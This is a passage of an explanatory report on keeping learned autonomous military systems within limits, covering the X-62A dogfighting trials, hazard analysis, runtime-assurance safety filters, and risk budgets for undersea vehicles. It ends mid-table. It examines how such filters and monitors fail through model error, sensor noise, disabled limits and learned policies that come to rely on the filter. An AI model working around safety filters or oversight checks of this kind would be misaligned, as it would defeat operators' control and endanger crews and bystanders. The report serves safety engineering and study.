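A speaker in DARPA's video on the campaign, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, reports no violations of the training rules and credits the X-62A's safety features with letting the teams take greater technical risks. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, described compliance with those rules as central to what the programme means by trust. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), he told reporters that an agent must achieve the aims of the fight while following the norms, even if it sometimes behaves unlike a human.

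The 21 flights did not all test the same policy. The War Zone reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and crews could switch between versions in the air. If a single policy had flown all 21 flights without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 13 per cent per flight. If the final version flew only three of them, its upper bound is 63 per cent. Only the September flights included a live opponent, so the earlier ones provide very little evidence about whether the agents keep clear of another aircraft.

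Each flight contained several engagements, which adds some evidence, though they were not independent trials. Fortune (2024) counted about two dozen further flights of this kind between September 2023 and May 2024 and reported that some versions were beating human pilots. Rapid revision was one of the programme's achievements and probably made the agents better, but each revision also largely reset the count of clean missions.

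The public evidence has other gaps. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents gave up much performance to follow the rules. Kohler's account of the unused safety switch leaves out the number of automatic trips, which matter at least as much. An agent that often pushed the jet towards its limits, and had control taken away each time, would be a poor candidate for an aircraft without the trips. Valpiani also said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning software for flight-critical systems.

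### Listing what could go wrong

People discovered the head-on attacks and the hasty gun runs by watching the agents fly. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) try to find the missing rules before any flight. They study a planned test, Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation behind a manned aircraft, a gentler task than dogfighting.

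The method starts with the accidents the team wants to prevent, such as a death or the destruction of the aircraft, and derives requirements from them. The team next lists the hazards that could lead to those accidents. In this case there are six, including coming too close to another aircraft, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvring hard enough to injure the safety pilot. The team then draws a diagram of everything that sends a command or a report, from the ground station down to the network.

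For each signal in the diagram, the analysts ask whether it would be unsafe in four circumstances:

- the sender gives it when it should not
- the sender fails to give it
- it lasts too long or stops too soon
- it comes too early or too late

Each "yes" is an unsafe control action, and the team works out how it could happen and what would prevent it. The lead aircraft's position report, for instance, is unsafe if it is wrong or missing, because the network may then steer towards the other jet. The resulting requirements include sensor checks on the lead aircraft, a check by the wingman that the data it receives is plausible, and a contingency plan for errors that are too large.

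This systematic questioning turned up things the first design lacked, including a check that the aircraft starts far enough inside its boundary to turn before reaching it.

Hobbs and colleagues also wrote down four flying norms, three of them as formulas. They collected these alongside the list of unsafe actions rather than deriving them from it. The norms are soft, so the engineers use them to steer training and let the safety pilot decide whether a breach matters. For example, briefly crossing another jet's wake may be harmless, but staying in it is not.

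The separation norm applies when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The wingman must stay behind the lead, with its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. The gap is

gap = L cos θ − 25 − 25

where L is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft's reference points and θ is the angle off the lead's tail. Hobbs and colleagues take 25 feet from the wingman's nose to its reference point, and the example here assumes the same for the lead's tail. At 200 feet and 45 degrees off the tail, the gap is about 91 feet, which is fine. At the same distance and 70 degrees, it is only 18 feet.

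A vague instruction not to crowd the lead has become a limit that a computer can check from two position reports. The smoothness norm, however, lost part of its meaning when it was turned into a formula. As worded, it requires the wingman to avoid abrupt turns, accelerations and climbs towards the lead when the two are 100 to 300 feet apart, and to close at less than 10 feet a second. The formula uses only the difference in horizontal velocity, so a wingman climbing into the lead from directly below, with its horizontal velocity matched, would get a perfect score of zero.

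Errors like that are easy to correct once somebody sees them, and a written formula at least gives reviewers something to check. The larger difficulty is that the list applies to only one task. Have Leash assumes daylight, clear weather, no enemy and a lead aircraft that flies predictably. Its separation norm covers only aircraft within 500 feet of each other, not nose-to-nose passes at 2,000 feet like those of 2023. A dogfight needs its own list, and an actual war would need another because the other aircraft would be much less cooperative.

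### Missile evasion and live sensors

In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents that dodge missiles. To deal with distribution shift, engineers trained dozens of agents in deliberately simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agents had practised on. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five were tested on the X-62A in about half a dozen flights that autumn, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of an American aerospace engineering society.

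The missiles existed only in software. A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the jet exceeded its safety parameters, at which point the crew took over. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and describes the transfer from simulation as robust, but does not break the test points down by outcome. The participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether the agents would fly as they had in simulation, and that the agents mostly did. Evading every missile was not the aim, they said, because some were impossible to evade.

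One agent turned left in an unexpected way, by banking right and pushing the nose over, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A fighter pilot on the project said that some of the agents' manoeuvres were not recognisable as traditional ways to evade a missile. An uncrewed aircraft could fly that turn without trouble, but Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that Lockheed also sees the software as a possible aid for pilots in crewed jets. In that case, somebody has to decide how much negative g a crew should tolerate and write that limit into the requirements.

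Until recently, the agents did not have to find their opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on simulated air combat, noted in May 2025 that the X-62A's flights lacked real sensors, contested conditions and uncooperative adversaries. Real sensors were added in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent used an infrared pod to track a live T-38 jet and flew 27 intercepts over eight flights. It does not give the number of attempts or mention jamming or decoys.

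When two test aircraft share their positions, "stay 1,000 feet away" is a measurable limit. In combat, the other aircraft will not send its position. A passive infrared sensor can measure its direction but cannot directly measure its distance, so software must estimate the distance and follow the right object. This makes the separation rule less certain, because it now depends partly on recognising the other aircraft.

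In the same month, the X-62A flew a parallel test programme called Have Holidays. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, writes that the programme included an agent from an outside developer and a set of "enhanced safety rules" to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set. To work on another company's agent, such rules have to act on its commands in flight, because they cannot depend on how that company trained it.

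## An aircraft filter that enforces altitude, load and boundary limits

Rules that act on an agent's commands in flight are a form of runtime assurance, and engineers often call the component that applies them a safety filter. In September 2024, such a filter on the X-62A kept the jet above a floor, below a ceiling and inside a boundary while a human pilot tried to break those limits. The evidence about using filters with learned policies comes instead from simulations and small drones.

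### Switching to a trusted backup

Runtime assurance began as a switch between a capable controller that is too complicated or too new to trust fully and a less capable one that engineers have checked thoroughly. A monitor passes on the first controller's commands until the system is about to reach a state from which the second could not rescue it, then switches to the second. Control engineers proposed this design, called a Simplex architecture, in the 1990s as a safe way to upgrade control software on a running system. Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, count the "safe mode" of spacecraft as a rudimentary version, in which the spacecraft responds to a fault by recharging from its solar panels and trying to regain contact with the ground.

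F-16 fighters carry a version of this filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Popular Science describes how the software saved two pilots who passed out from high g-forces over Nevada within six months of each other. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. According to the laboratory, 75 per cent of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of those crashes. The F-35 received the technology in 2019. In December 2026 Israel's defence ministry signed a contract to fit a similar system to its F-16s,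 according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

A count of saves leaves out the times the system pulled up unnecessarily. Those matter because pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command's design rules therefore say that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, which means it has to pull up late but still in time to avoid the crash.

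### Why a monitor has to look at the backup

A common way to decide when to switch to the backup controller is to simulate the untrusted controller a few seconds ahead and switch if it would break a limit. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues show with counterexamples in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this does not guarantee safety, because inertia and delay may leave the backup controller unable to avoid breaking a limit by the time it takes over.

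Suppose a jet is flying straight at a geofence at 200 metres a second, and the monitor projects its path five seconds ahead. The monitor first predicts a breach when the fence is 1,000 metres away. If the jet's backup manoeuvre is a turn that needs more than two kilometres, the jet will cross the fence.

The monitor should instead simulate the backup to check whether it would still work if it started now. The states from which the backup would work form the recoverable set, and the monitor has to switch to the backup before the aircraft leaves that set. Miller and colleagues point out that this rule is safe but sometimes takes control away from the untrusted controller unnecessarily.

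### How Guardrails decides what is recoverable

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, the filter that flew on the X-62A. The filter represents each limit as a safety function h that is zero or more while the aircraft is within the limit. For a floor at 18,700 feet, h is the altitude minus 18,700. For a ceiling at 22,700 feet, h is 22,700 minus the altitude. For a geofence, the filter starts with the distance to the fence and converts it into a time to collision.

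To combine several limits, the filter takes the smallest value:

h(x) = min h_i(x)

Here x is the aircraft's state, including its position, altitude, attitude and load. The minimum is zero or more only if every limit holds, whatever units the engineers use, but its size depends on the units. A jet 500 feet above the floor and four seconds from the fence gets a value of 4 if nobody rescales the numbers. Because how strongly the filter intervenes depends on this value, engineers have to make the scales comparable.

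A positive h is not enough, because a jet diving steeply at 18,800 feet has not yet broken the floor but is about to. Guardrails therefore predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately, and calculates

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

where φ_b(θ, x) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre and T is how far ahead the prediction runs. The function h_b is zero or more in a small set of states where the backup can keep every limit indefinitely. So h_I is zero or more when the backup would respect every limit on the way and finish somewhere it can stay safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction for learned policies in general.

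An aircraft that starts in this recoverable set and follows the backup manoeuvre will stay in the set, because the filter has already checked the whole path and the backup can maintain the condition in which the path ends.

Such a condition is hard to find. For a quadrotor, it is hovering inside the fence, and Singletary and colleagues report one that stopped from over 100 kilometres an hour without crossing it. A jet cannot hover, so its backup is to make a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter, then fly away from the fence. This is enough for one straight fence, but in a closed box the jet would eventually reach the opposite side, so a planner would need a backup that can continue indefinitely, such as circling.

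### Sharing control between the pilot and the backup

A switch hands over control all at once, which is disruptive for a crew and usually ends whatever the aircraft was doing. The X-62A's older safety trips work this way. Guardrails instead blends the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) u_desired + λ u_backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

The number β sets how early the filter begins to act. Far inside the recoverable set, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. At the edge, where h_I is zero, λ is one and the aircraft follows only the backup.

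Suppose h_I is in seconds and β is 0.5. The backup makes up less than 1 per cent of the command with ten seconds to spare, 14 per cent with four seconds and 61 per cent with one second. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second towards the fence and the backup commands 10 degrees a second away from it, the two cancel when λ reaches 0.8, with about 0.45 seconds to spare, and the jet stops rolling towards the fence.

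The guarantee holds whether the desired command comes from a human pilot, a script or a neural network, because the backup's share reaches 100 per cent at the edge. The theorem requires the aircraft to start inside the recoverable set. It also requires the desired command to vary continuously with the aircraft's state, a mild condition that ordinary neural networks meet. The command can still change suddenly over time, such as when a pilot jerks the stick.

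The practical margin can still depend on the controller. If a network commanded 160 degrees a second instead of 40, the commands would cancel with only about 0.12 seconds to spare. Both aircraft are mathematically safe, but the faster command leaves much less room for errors in the model.

Most filters of this family choose a command by optimisation instead, using a control barrier function. This is a safety function h for which, from every safe state, at least one available command satisfies

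dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

for a chosen positive number α. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Suppose the filter sets the patrol drone's speed, h is its distance from the edge of its box, and α is 0.2 per second. The drone may approach at 20 metres a second when it is 100 metres away, but at only 10 metres a second when it is 50 metres away. At each step, the filter picks the allowed command closest to the one the policy wanted.

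The drone can stop from 20 metres a second in 50 metres, so this filter gives up some of the patrol area. Doubling α would let the drone start braking 50 metres from the boundary, but it would then have to brake at 8 metres per second squared, twice what it can manage. Limits on braking and turning make valid barrier functions hard to find. Predicting a backup manoeuvre avoids this difficulty. An optimising filter then has to calculate both h_I and how it changes with every part of the state, which is slow for a model as large as an aircraft's, whereas blending needs only the value of h_I.

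### Turning away from a fence

In a level turn, the bank angle φ determines both how hard the turn presses on the crew and how much room it needs. The load is 1/cos φ, in multiples of g, and the radius is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius is 40,000 / (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.35 kilometres. A jet flying straight at the fence gets one radius closer before it is parallel, so the turn has to begin at least 2.35 kilometres away, about 12 seconds before the jet would reach the fence. If the jet takes two seconds to roll into the turn, the filter has to start the manoeuvre up to 400 metres earlier.

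| Bank angle | Load | Radius at 200 m/s | Radius at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 g | 4.1 km | 9.2 km |
| 60° | 2 g | 2.35 km | 5.3 km |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.1 km | 2.5 km |

The limits affect one another. A load limit of 4 g restricts a level turn to about 75 degrees of bank, so at 200 metres a second the jet needs at least a kilometre to turn away from a fence ahead of it. A planner who lowers the load limit to protect the crew also shrinks the area in which the aircraft can fly freely. At 60 degrees of bank, the jet could not circle inside a box less than 4.7 kilometres wide.

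The distance the jet needs to turn away also depends on its angle of approach. If its path meets the fence at an angle a, the turn needs a distance of R(1 − cos a), measured perpendicular to the fence. At 30 degrees that is only about 315 metres, so a filter that predicts the actual manoeuvre can let the jet fly close beside a fence while keeping it well back from one straight ahead.

An altitude floor makes the calculation harder. In the simplified model behind Guardrails, a jet at 200 metres a second that pulls out of a 30-degree dive at 4 g loses about 180 metres with its wings level. If it is also banked at 60 degrees to avoid a fence, it loses about 510 metres, because only half of the lift then acts upwards. A filter that checked each limit separately, using the best manoeuvre for that limit, could pass both checks when no single manoeuvre would satisfy both limits. Guardrails avoids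 this by testing one predicted path against all the limits.

### The flights of September 2024

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights on the X-62A. In the altitude test, the jet started just under 21,000 feet. The pilot tried to push it through the 22,700-foot ceiling and then the 18,700-foot floor, but the jet stayed between them. The backup never took complete control, and the filter quickly returned control when the pilot steered away from a limit.

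In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. The filter banked the jet until it was flying alongside the boundary, and for about 25 seconds the pilot commanded hard rolls towards it without crossing it. Later tests combined the geofence with altitude and load limits. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. In another, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees, about the steepest level turn that the 4 g limit allows.

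The load limit was the exception. The filter enforced it by clamping the load command to between 0.2 and 4 g instead of predicting a backup manoeuvre. The command stayed within that range, but the measured load briefly went outside it by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, and an overshoot that small was probably harmless to the crew. But a hard limit has to hold on every run, and this one did not. They suggest clamping the command a little inside the true limit, or using a better model of how the aircraft responds.

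The filter was also less smooth near the altitude limits than one might expect from the equations. As the pilot kept pushing, λ rose and fell and the jet bounced gently. Cutting the pilot's authority more sharply would have reduced the bouncing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot some control. The filter also began to act rather far above the altitude floor, which wastes airspace.

Fourteen successes would be weak evidence on their own. If the tests were independent, and ignoring the load overshoots, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be 19 per cent per test. But here the tests support a proof, so they are mainly useful for checking whether the proof's model is close enough to the real jet.

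### What the proof assumes

The proof simplifies the aircraft to a point mass whose nose always points in its direction of travel, with no angle of attack or sideslip. Roll rate and load each follow their commands with a simple lag and never overshoot. Gravity and the load are the only accelerations, and there is no wind. The measured load went past 4 g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way.

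Wind would matter more for the fence. At 60 degrees of bank, the first 90 degrees of the turn take about 18 seconds, so a wind of 20 metres a second blowing towards the fence would push the jet about 370 metres closer. The model also leaves out changes in airspeed. If the jet sped up from 200 to 220 metres a second in a dive, its turning radius would grow by about a fifth.

In some of the flights, the jet lost speed rapidly. A slower jet turns more tightly, which helps it avoid crossing the fence. But a jet that slows too much can stall, and none of the tested safety functions would detect that. The team proposes adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A filter enforces only the limits written into it, so people still need to search for missing ones.

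Engineers can protect against some errors in the model by adding margins. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) goes further and constructs a backup set that stays safe for every value of the uncertain parameters within a chosen range. The guarantee holds only within that range. A range that covers normal variation in an aircraft's weight may not cover battle damage, and a range wide enough for both could make the recoverable set very small.

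### Filters around learned policies

The human pilot was in one respect a harder test than a learned policy, since few policies will spend ten minutes deliberately trying to cross a boundary. But a network can change its commands many times a second and may have learned habits in training that appear only near a limit, and the flights did not test the filter against either behaviour.

The Air Force Research Laboratory has tested filters with learned policies in its STARS programme, a three-year effort to control satellites that inspect or service other satellites. Networks trained by reinforcement learning set the thrusts, and a filter checks them. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter can enforce 14 constraints at once, on such things as separation, speed, temperature, battery charge and where sensitive instruments point. An optimising filter enforces most of them. A limit on total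 fuel does not fit the barrier method, so a switching filter enforces it.

In the prototype interface, an operator can set the value of each limit, rank the limits by priority, and turn them on or off. Operators therefore have more control over the filter than over the network, where they can only choose between policies that engineers have already trained. But an operator can also switch off the wrong limit, and the team has not yet studied how operators use the interface.

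The programme also tried to prove a network safe without a filter. Working with Stanford researchers, the team proved that a satellite controlled by one network would always dock from anywhere in a bounded region, and never fast enough to crash. This is a stronger guarantee than a filter can give, because it shows that the satellite will finish the job as well as stay safe. But the task was two-dimensional, with few inputs and simple physics, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that current methods do not extend far beyond that.

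Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, flew some of these networks on quadrotors that imitated satellites inside a cage. Each network had learned to circle another spacecraft and inspect 99 points on its surface, but had not been trained on the safety limits. A filter added to one network kept the satellite within those limits and frequently intervened to enforce speed limits. The satellite flew a slightly tighter orbit and used less fuel, but it did not inspect all 99 points.

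The researchers also replaced the network with a controller designed to steer straight into the other spacecraft. In simulation, the filter held the satellite at the minimum permitted distance of 10 metres. The quadrotor strayed inside that limit because the filter used the simulated position and ignored the quadrotor's small deviations from it. When the filter used measurements from the laboratory's cameras instead, noise caused both the simulated satellite and the quadrotor to cross the limit. The satellite then settled around the boundary instead of continuing to a collision, because a barrier filter pushes a system back once h becomes negative. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a filter that allows for disturbances, without which the limit holds only approximately in the laboratory.

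### Whether a policy comes to depend on its filter

Engineers can also switch the filter on during training so that the learner never crashes, but the policy may then learn to rely on the filter for safety. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks and tested each one with the filter on and off. They concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that this is partly due to chance, since the same method produced both dependent and independent agents from different random starting points.

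The results below cover one training method and one type of switching filter. Some agents lost a small amount of reward each time the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
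| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty worked very well in three dimensions. In two, it narrowed the gap, but the agents still failed more than half the time without the filter, and the penalty made them perform worse with the filter. On an easier task, balancing a pendulum, all the agents succeeded either way. Across the study, the agents that did best without a filter were usually those trained without one and penalised for breaking limits. That approach requires the learner to break limits many times, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real aircraft.

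Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, explain how a policy can come to depend on a safety filter. If a robot proposes driving into an obstacle at full speed and the filter substitutes a gentle swerve, the training data pair the dangerous proposal with a good outcome, and the learner overvalues that proposal. The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the policy never learns how to escape them. In their tests, a policy trained this way by a standard method collided in 98 per cent of episodes once they removed the filter.

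Their remedy is to train on the commands the robot actually carried out and on invented near-collisions labelled with the filter's response. Robots that sensed only their surroundings then completed 1,800 simulated episodes with no filter and no collisions, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate at about 0.17 per cent per episode. In the hardest scenes, robots that could see everything still collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes. A policy trained with three robots also ran on teams of twenty, but stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight. The researchers flew up to five small quadrotors this way. These results are impressive for a policy on its own, but the method replaces a filter's hard limit with a probabilistic one.

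A policy's dependence on the filter may not matter if the filter always stays on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that the policy should train on the system it will run on, including the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a permanent filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), controllers trained without the filter needed more frequent updates on all three tasks and held their targets less well on two.

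These arguments are convincing for an aircraft whose filter cannot fail separately from its policy. But a military filter can lose its position data to jamming, and an operator may turn off a limit, as the STARS interface allows. In either case, a policy that has learned to rely on the filter should not keep flying. The safest arrangement is to disconnect the policy whenever the filter stops working and hand control to a person or to a simple backup that does not need the lost data. Engineers should also record how often the filter intervenes, since a policy that constantly needs correcting may crash the aircraft without it.

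### When the filter has to recognise something

Each of these filters calculates its safety margin from the state of the machine, such as its altitude, speed or distance from a fence. A limit that depends on recognition, such as "never mark an ambulance", gives the filter no such quantity to work from. The patrol drone does have an excellent backup, however, because it can switch off its laser.

Engineers could use a recognition network's score instead. If s is the score for "ambulance", they could set h = 0.1 − s and block the laser whenever h falls below zero. They could then prove that the drone never marks a vehicle scoring above 0.1. If an ambulance scores 0.02 because mud covers its markings, h is 0.08 and the laser stays on. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the network's score and not whether the vehicle is an ambulance.

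A wider margin can absorb a known position error, but a stricter threshold on s does not give the same protection against the network's errors. It would block more of the doubtful vehicles, but a network can also be wrong with high confidence, and only a threshold that blocks every vehicle would rule out such errors.

Both problems arise when the jet must keep clear of an aircraft that does not share its position. If an infrared sensor and its software estimate the distance to within 200 feet, a filter can enforce a 1,000-foot separation by keeping the jet 1,200 feet away. If the software has not detected the other aircraft, the filter has no distance to use. Singletary and colleagues propose adding the distance between aircraft to the safety function and using an evasive manoeuvre as the backup. This would work only for aircraft that the jet's sensors and software had already detected.

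## Undersea vehicles that must act without contact

A safety pilot could take control of the X-62A within seconds, but nobody can do that for a robot submarine on a long dive. Satellite links do not work at depth, and sound carries only short, intermittent messages that an enemy can disrupt. An operator therefore cannot give the vehicle new instructions when it meets something its orders do not cover, so the planner has to set its limits before launch.

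The vehicle can also estimate its position only roughly. As *Instantaneous Planning, Control and Safety for Navigation in Unknown Underwater Spaces* (2026) explains, water quickly weakens GPS signals. Undersea vehicles therefore need expensive inertial sensors, pre-installed beacons, or regular trips to the surface for a fix. Between fixes the error grows. If the navigation software's estimate of the current is off by 0.1 metres a second, its estimate of the vehicle's position will be off by 3.6 kilometres after ten hours.

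A sonar that measures speed over the seabed reduces this drift, but staying on course can still be hard. *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) describes a sea trial in Barbados in which a vehicle with such a sonar strayed noticeably from its planned path. The researchers blamed strong currents and a route planned without accounting for limits on how the vehicle could move. Sonar also works less well where the seabed is cluttered or the speed of sound varies with depth.

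"Stay inside the box" could be a hard limit for the patrol drone, but an undersea vehicle's position is uncertain, so the same limit usually holds only with some probability.

### Requirements for what must not happen

Armed forces usually buy a system by listing what it must do, such as detect a given share of mines or navigate to a given precision. Such a list is not enough for learned software, according to *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School study by a US Navy commander and a Navy submarine engineer. A learned search routine could meet its detection target and still cut across a restricted area, because nothing on the list rules that out. Engineers cannot foresee every such route, and at depth no operator can call the vehicle back.

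Fasano and Silva therefore want programmes to give equal weight to negative requirements, which state what a system must not do under any conditions. These might forbid certain targets, manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure or entry into an area without authorisation, or specify when the mission must end. Many such prohibitions already exist, but Fasano and Silva find that most are implicit in safety analyses and policy guidance. Programmes seldom manage and test them as formal requirements.

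Engineers would derive the prohibitions from hazard analysis, mission analysis, legal review and ethical assessment. For each prohibition, they have to record the specific hazard, law or policy behind it, the component that enforces it and the tests that check it. To avoid damaging telecommunications cables, for example, they might prohibit the vehicle from coming within 200 metres of a charted cable. A program would enforce this by comparing the vehicle's position with the chart, and testers would try to make the program fail by adding a strong current, cutting off the sonar or feeding in a false position. If somebody later proposes reducing the distance to 100 metres, reviewers can look up which hazard the limit was meant to prevent.

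Hobbs and colleagues used hazard analysis in much the same way to find missing rules for formation flying. Fasano and Silva's addition is mainly administrative but useful. The programme keeps the prohibitions on record, under formal control, as suppliers and software change.

The cable example also shows why "under any conditions" is too strong. The vehicle can keep 200 metres from a charted cable only as accurately as it can navigate. If the cable is not on the chart, the vehicle has to recognise it.

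### A sidecar for the prohibitions

Fasano and Silva divide the vehicle's mission software into two containers, which are software packages that run separately. The main container holds the learned software that plans the mission and makes decisions. The other, called a sidecar, holds the negative requirements, or prohibitions, and blocks any decision that would break one. This applies runtime assurance to mission decisions as well as to steering. Engineers can retrain or replace the learned software without changing the prohibitions.

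They would ideally give the sidecar to a different contractor, or at least put it under a separate contract item, so that the people who optimise mission performance do not also control the limits. This seems wise, because a team judged by its win-loss record has little reason to keep a limit that makes it win less often. Lockheed, for example, chose its dogfighting finalist by win-loss record.

But this independence is organisational, and Fasano and Silva do not require separate hardware. Using a separate contractor does not protect against a position error that both containers share. For that, the sidecar also needs its own navigation data, or at least a wide enough margin for error.

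The sidecar is also meant to hold rules of engagement, legal restrictions and ethical boundaries as executable logic, which Fasano and Silva describe as delegated human judgment. That description is fair for a restricted area drawn on a chart, but much less convincing for a rule such as "do not interfere with civilian infrastructure", because the vehicle must first recognise the infrastructure. People also cannot encode in advance their judgment of a situation they have not imagined.

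### Following one programme, and retesting it

Fasano and Silva apply their scheme to an imagined programme for a medium or large vehicle that crews launch from a pier. The vehicle spends long periods in contested waters, where it maps the seabed, listens for sounds and places or monitors sensors. Learned software plans its route, adapts its search and manages its energy.

The team starts by listing unacceptable outcomes as well as desired ones. The vehicle must not enter restricted areas, come too close to undersea infrastructure or continue its mission with degraded sensors. The team adds these prohibitions to the formal requirements and designs the sidecar alongside the mission software. It also defines early how the two containers connect to each other and to the vehicle's controls, so that different suppliers can work on each part. Testers simulate conditions they cannot safely create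 at sea, such as enemy interference. They write test cases in which the vehicle must abort, go to a safe state or refuse an action.

Whenever engineers change the mission software, they must check it again against the same prohibitions. Even if the sidecar blocks every breach, new software can take the vehicle to its limits more often. Suppose the old version triggers an abort in one mission in 50 and the new version in one in five, and one abort in 20 loses the vehicle. The vehicle obeys every prohibition with either version, but the chance of losing it through an abort rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent per mission. A retest should therefore count the sidecar's interventions as well as any breaches.

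Sea trials alone could not keep up with frequent updates. About 3,000 missions without a breach are needed to support a claim that the breach rate is below 0.1 per cent. At 20 hours each, they would occupy one vehicle for nearly seven years, so most retesting has to happen in simulation.

Fasano and Silva's study is conceptual and reports no performance trial of a sidecar or vehicle. They acknowledge that any reduction in risk is an inference.

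### Dividing a risk budget

A prohibition needs a number as well if the vehicle might break it by accident. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, note that zero risk is often impossible, because there is usually some chance of a disturbance large enough to push a vehicle over a limit. They let the user state an acceptable probability, as in an order to reach A by way of B within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001 per cent chance of failure. The planning software then chooses commands u to

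minimise J(u), subject to Pr(the vehicle breaks a limit during the mission) ≤ δ

Here J is the quantity to be minimised, such as time or energy, and δ is the risk budget for the mission. The condition on the probability is called a chance constraint. Without it, the route with the lowest J tends to run along the edge of a restricted area, where a small disturbance can cause a breach.

The probability for a whole mission is hard to calculate because an error on one leg carries over to the next. Planners therefore often use the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If a mission has 20 legs and a limit of 1 per cent, the simplest division allows each leg 0.05 per cent. If every leg stays within its share, the mission stays within 1 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

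This is cautious partly because the sum counts a mission twice if it breaks a limit on two legs. If the legs are independent, the double counting hardly matters, since the true total is 1 − 0.9995^20, or 0.995 per cent. But if one faulty compass causes all the breaches, they might all fall on the same few missions, and the true total could be as low as 0.05 per cent.

An even split also wastes whatever risk a leg does not use. Suppose the vehicle has to map a ridge closely on two of its 20 legs, and its height error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Splitting the mission's 1 per cent limit evenly allows a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting the ridge on each crossing, so the vehicle must aim to pass 33 metres above the top. The other 18 legs run through deep water, where the risk is only 0.001 per cent each, or 0.018 per cent in total. That leaves 0.491 per cent for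 each ridge crossing, which lets the vehicle aim to pass 26 metres above the top.

### A planner for Monterey Bay

A computer can find an uneven division by itself, as Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, showed with an undersea vehicle. Their planner starts with an even split and finds the best route. It then takes back some of the allowance wherever the route stays clear of its safety margin, shares it equally among the places where the route touches the margin, and plans again. If δ_t is the allowance at step t and p_t is the risk the vehicle actually runs there, a step with risk to spare gets a new allowance of

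αδ_t + (1 − α)p_t

With α set to 0.3, one round would leave each deep-water leg in the ridge example with about 0.016 per cent and raise each crossing from 0.05 to about 0.36 per cent. Further rounds would bring each crossing closer to 0.491 per cent. The route never gets worse from one round to the next, though the method may not find the best possible division.

Ono and Williams tested the planner in simulation, using a motion model of the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute's Dorado vehicle and real depth data from the bay. The vehicle had to stay as close to the seafloor as possible for 100 seconds, divided into 20 steps, with at most a 5 per cent chance of hitting it. They compared three planners and ran each plan through 100,000 simulated trials.

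| Planner | Chance of hitting the seafloor | Altitude score (lower is better) | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with even allocation | Under 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 s |
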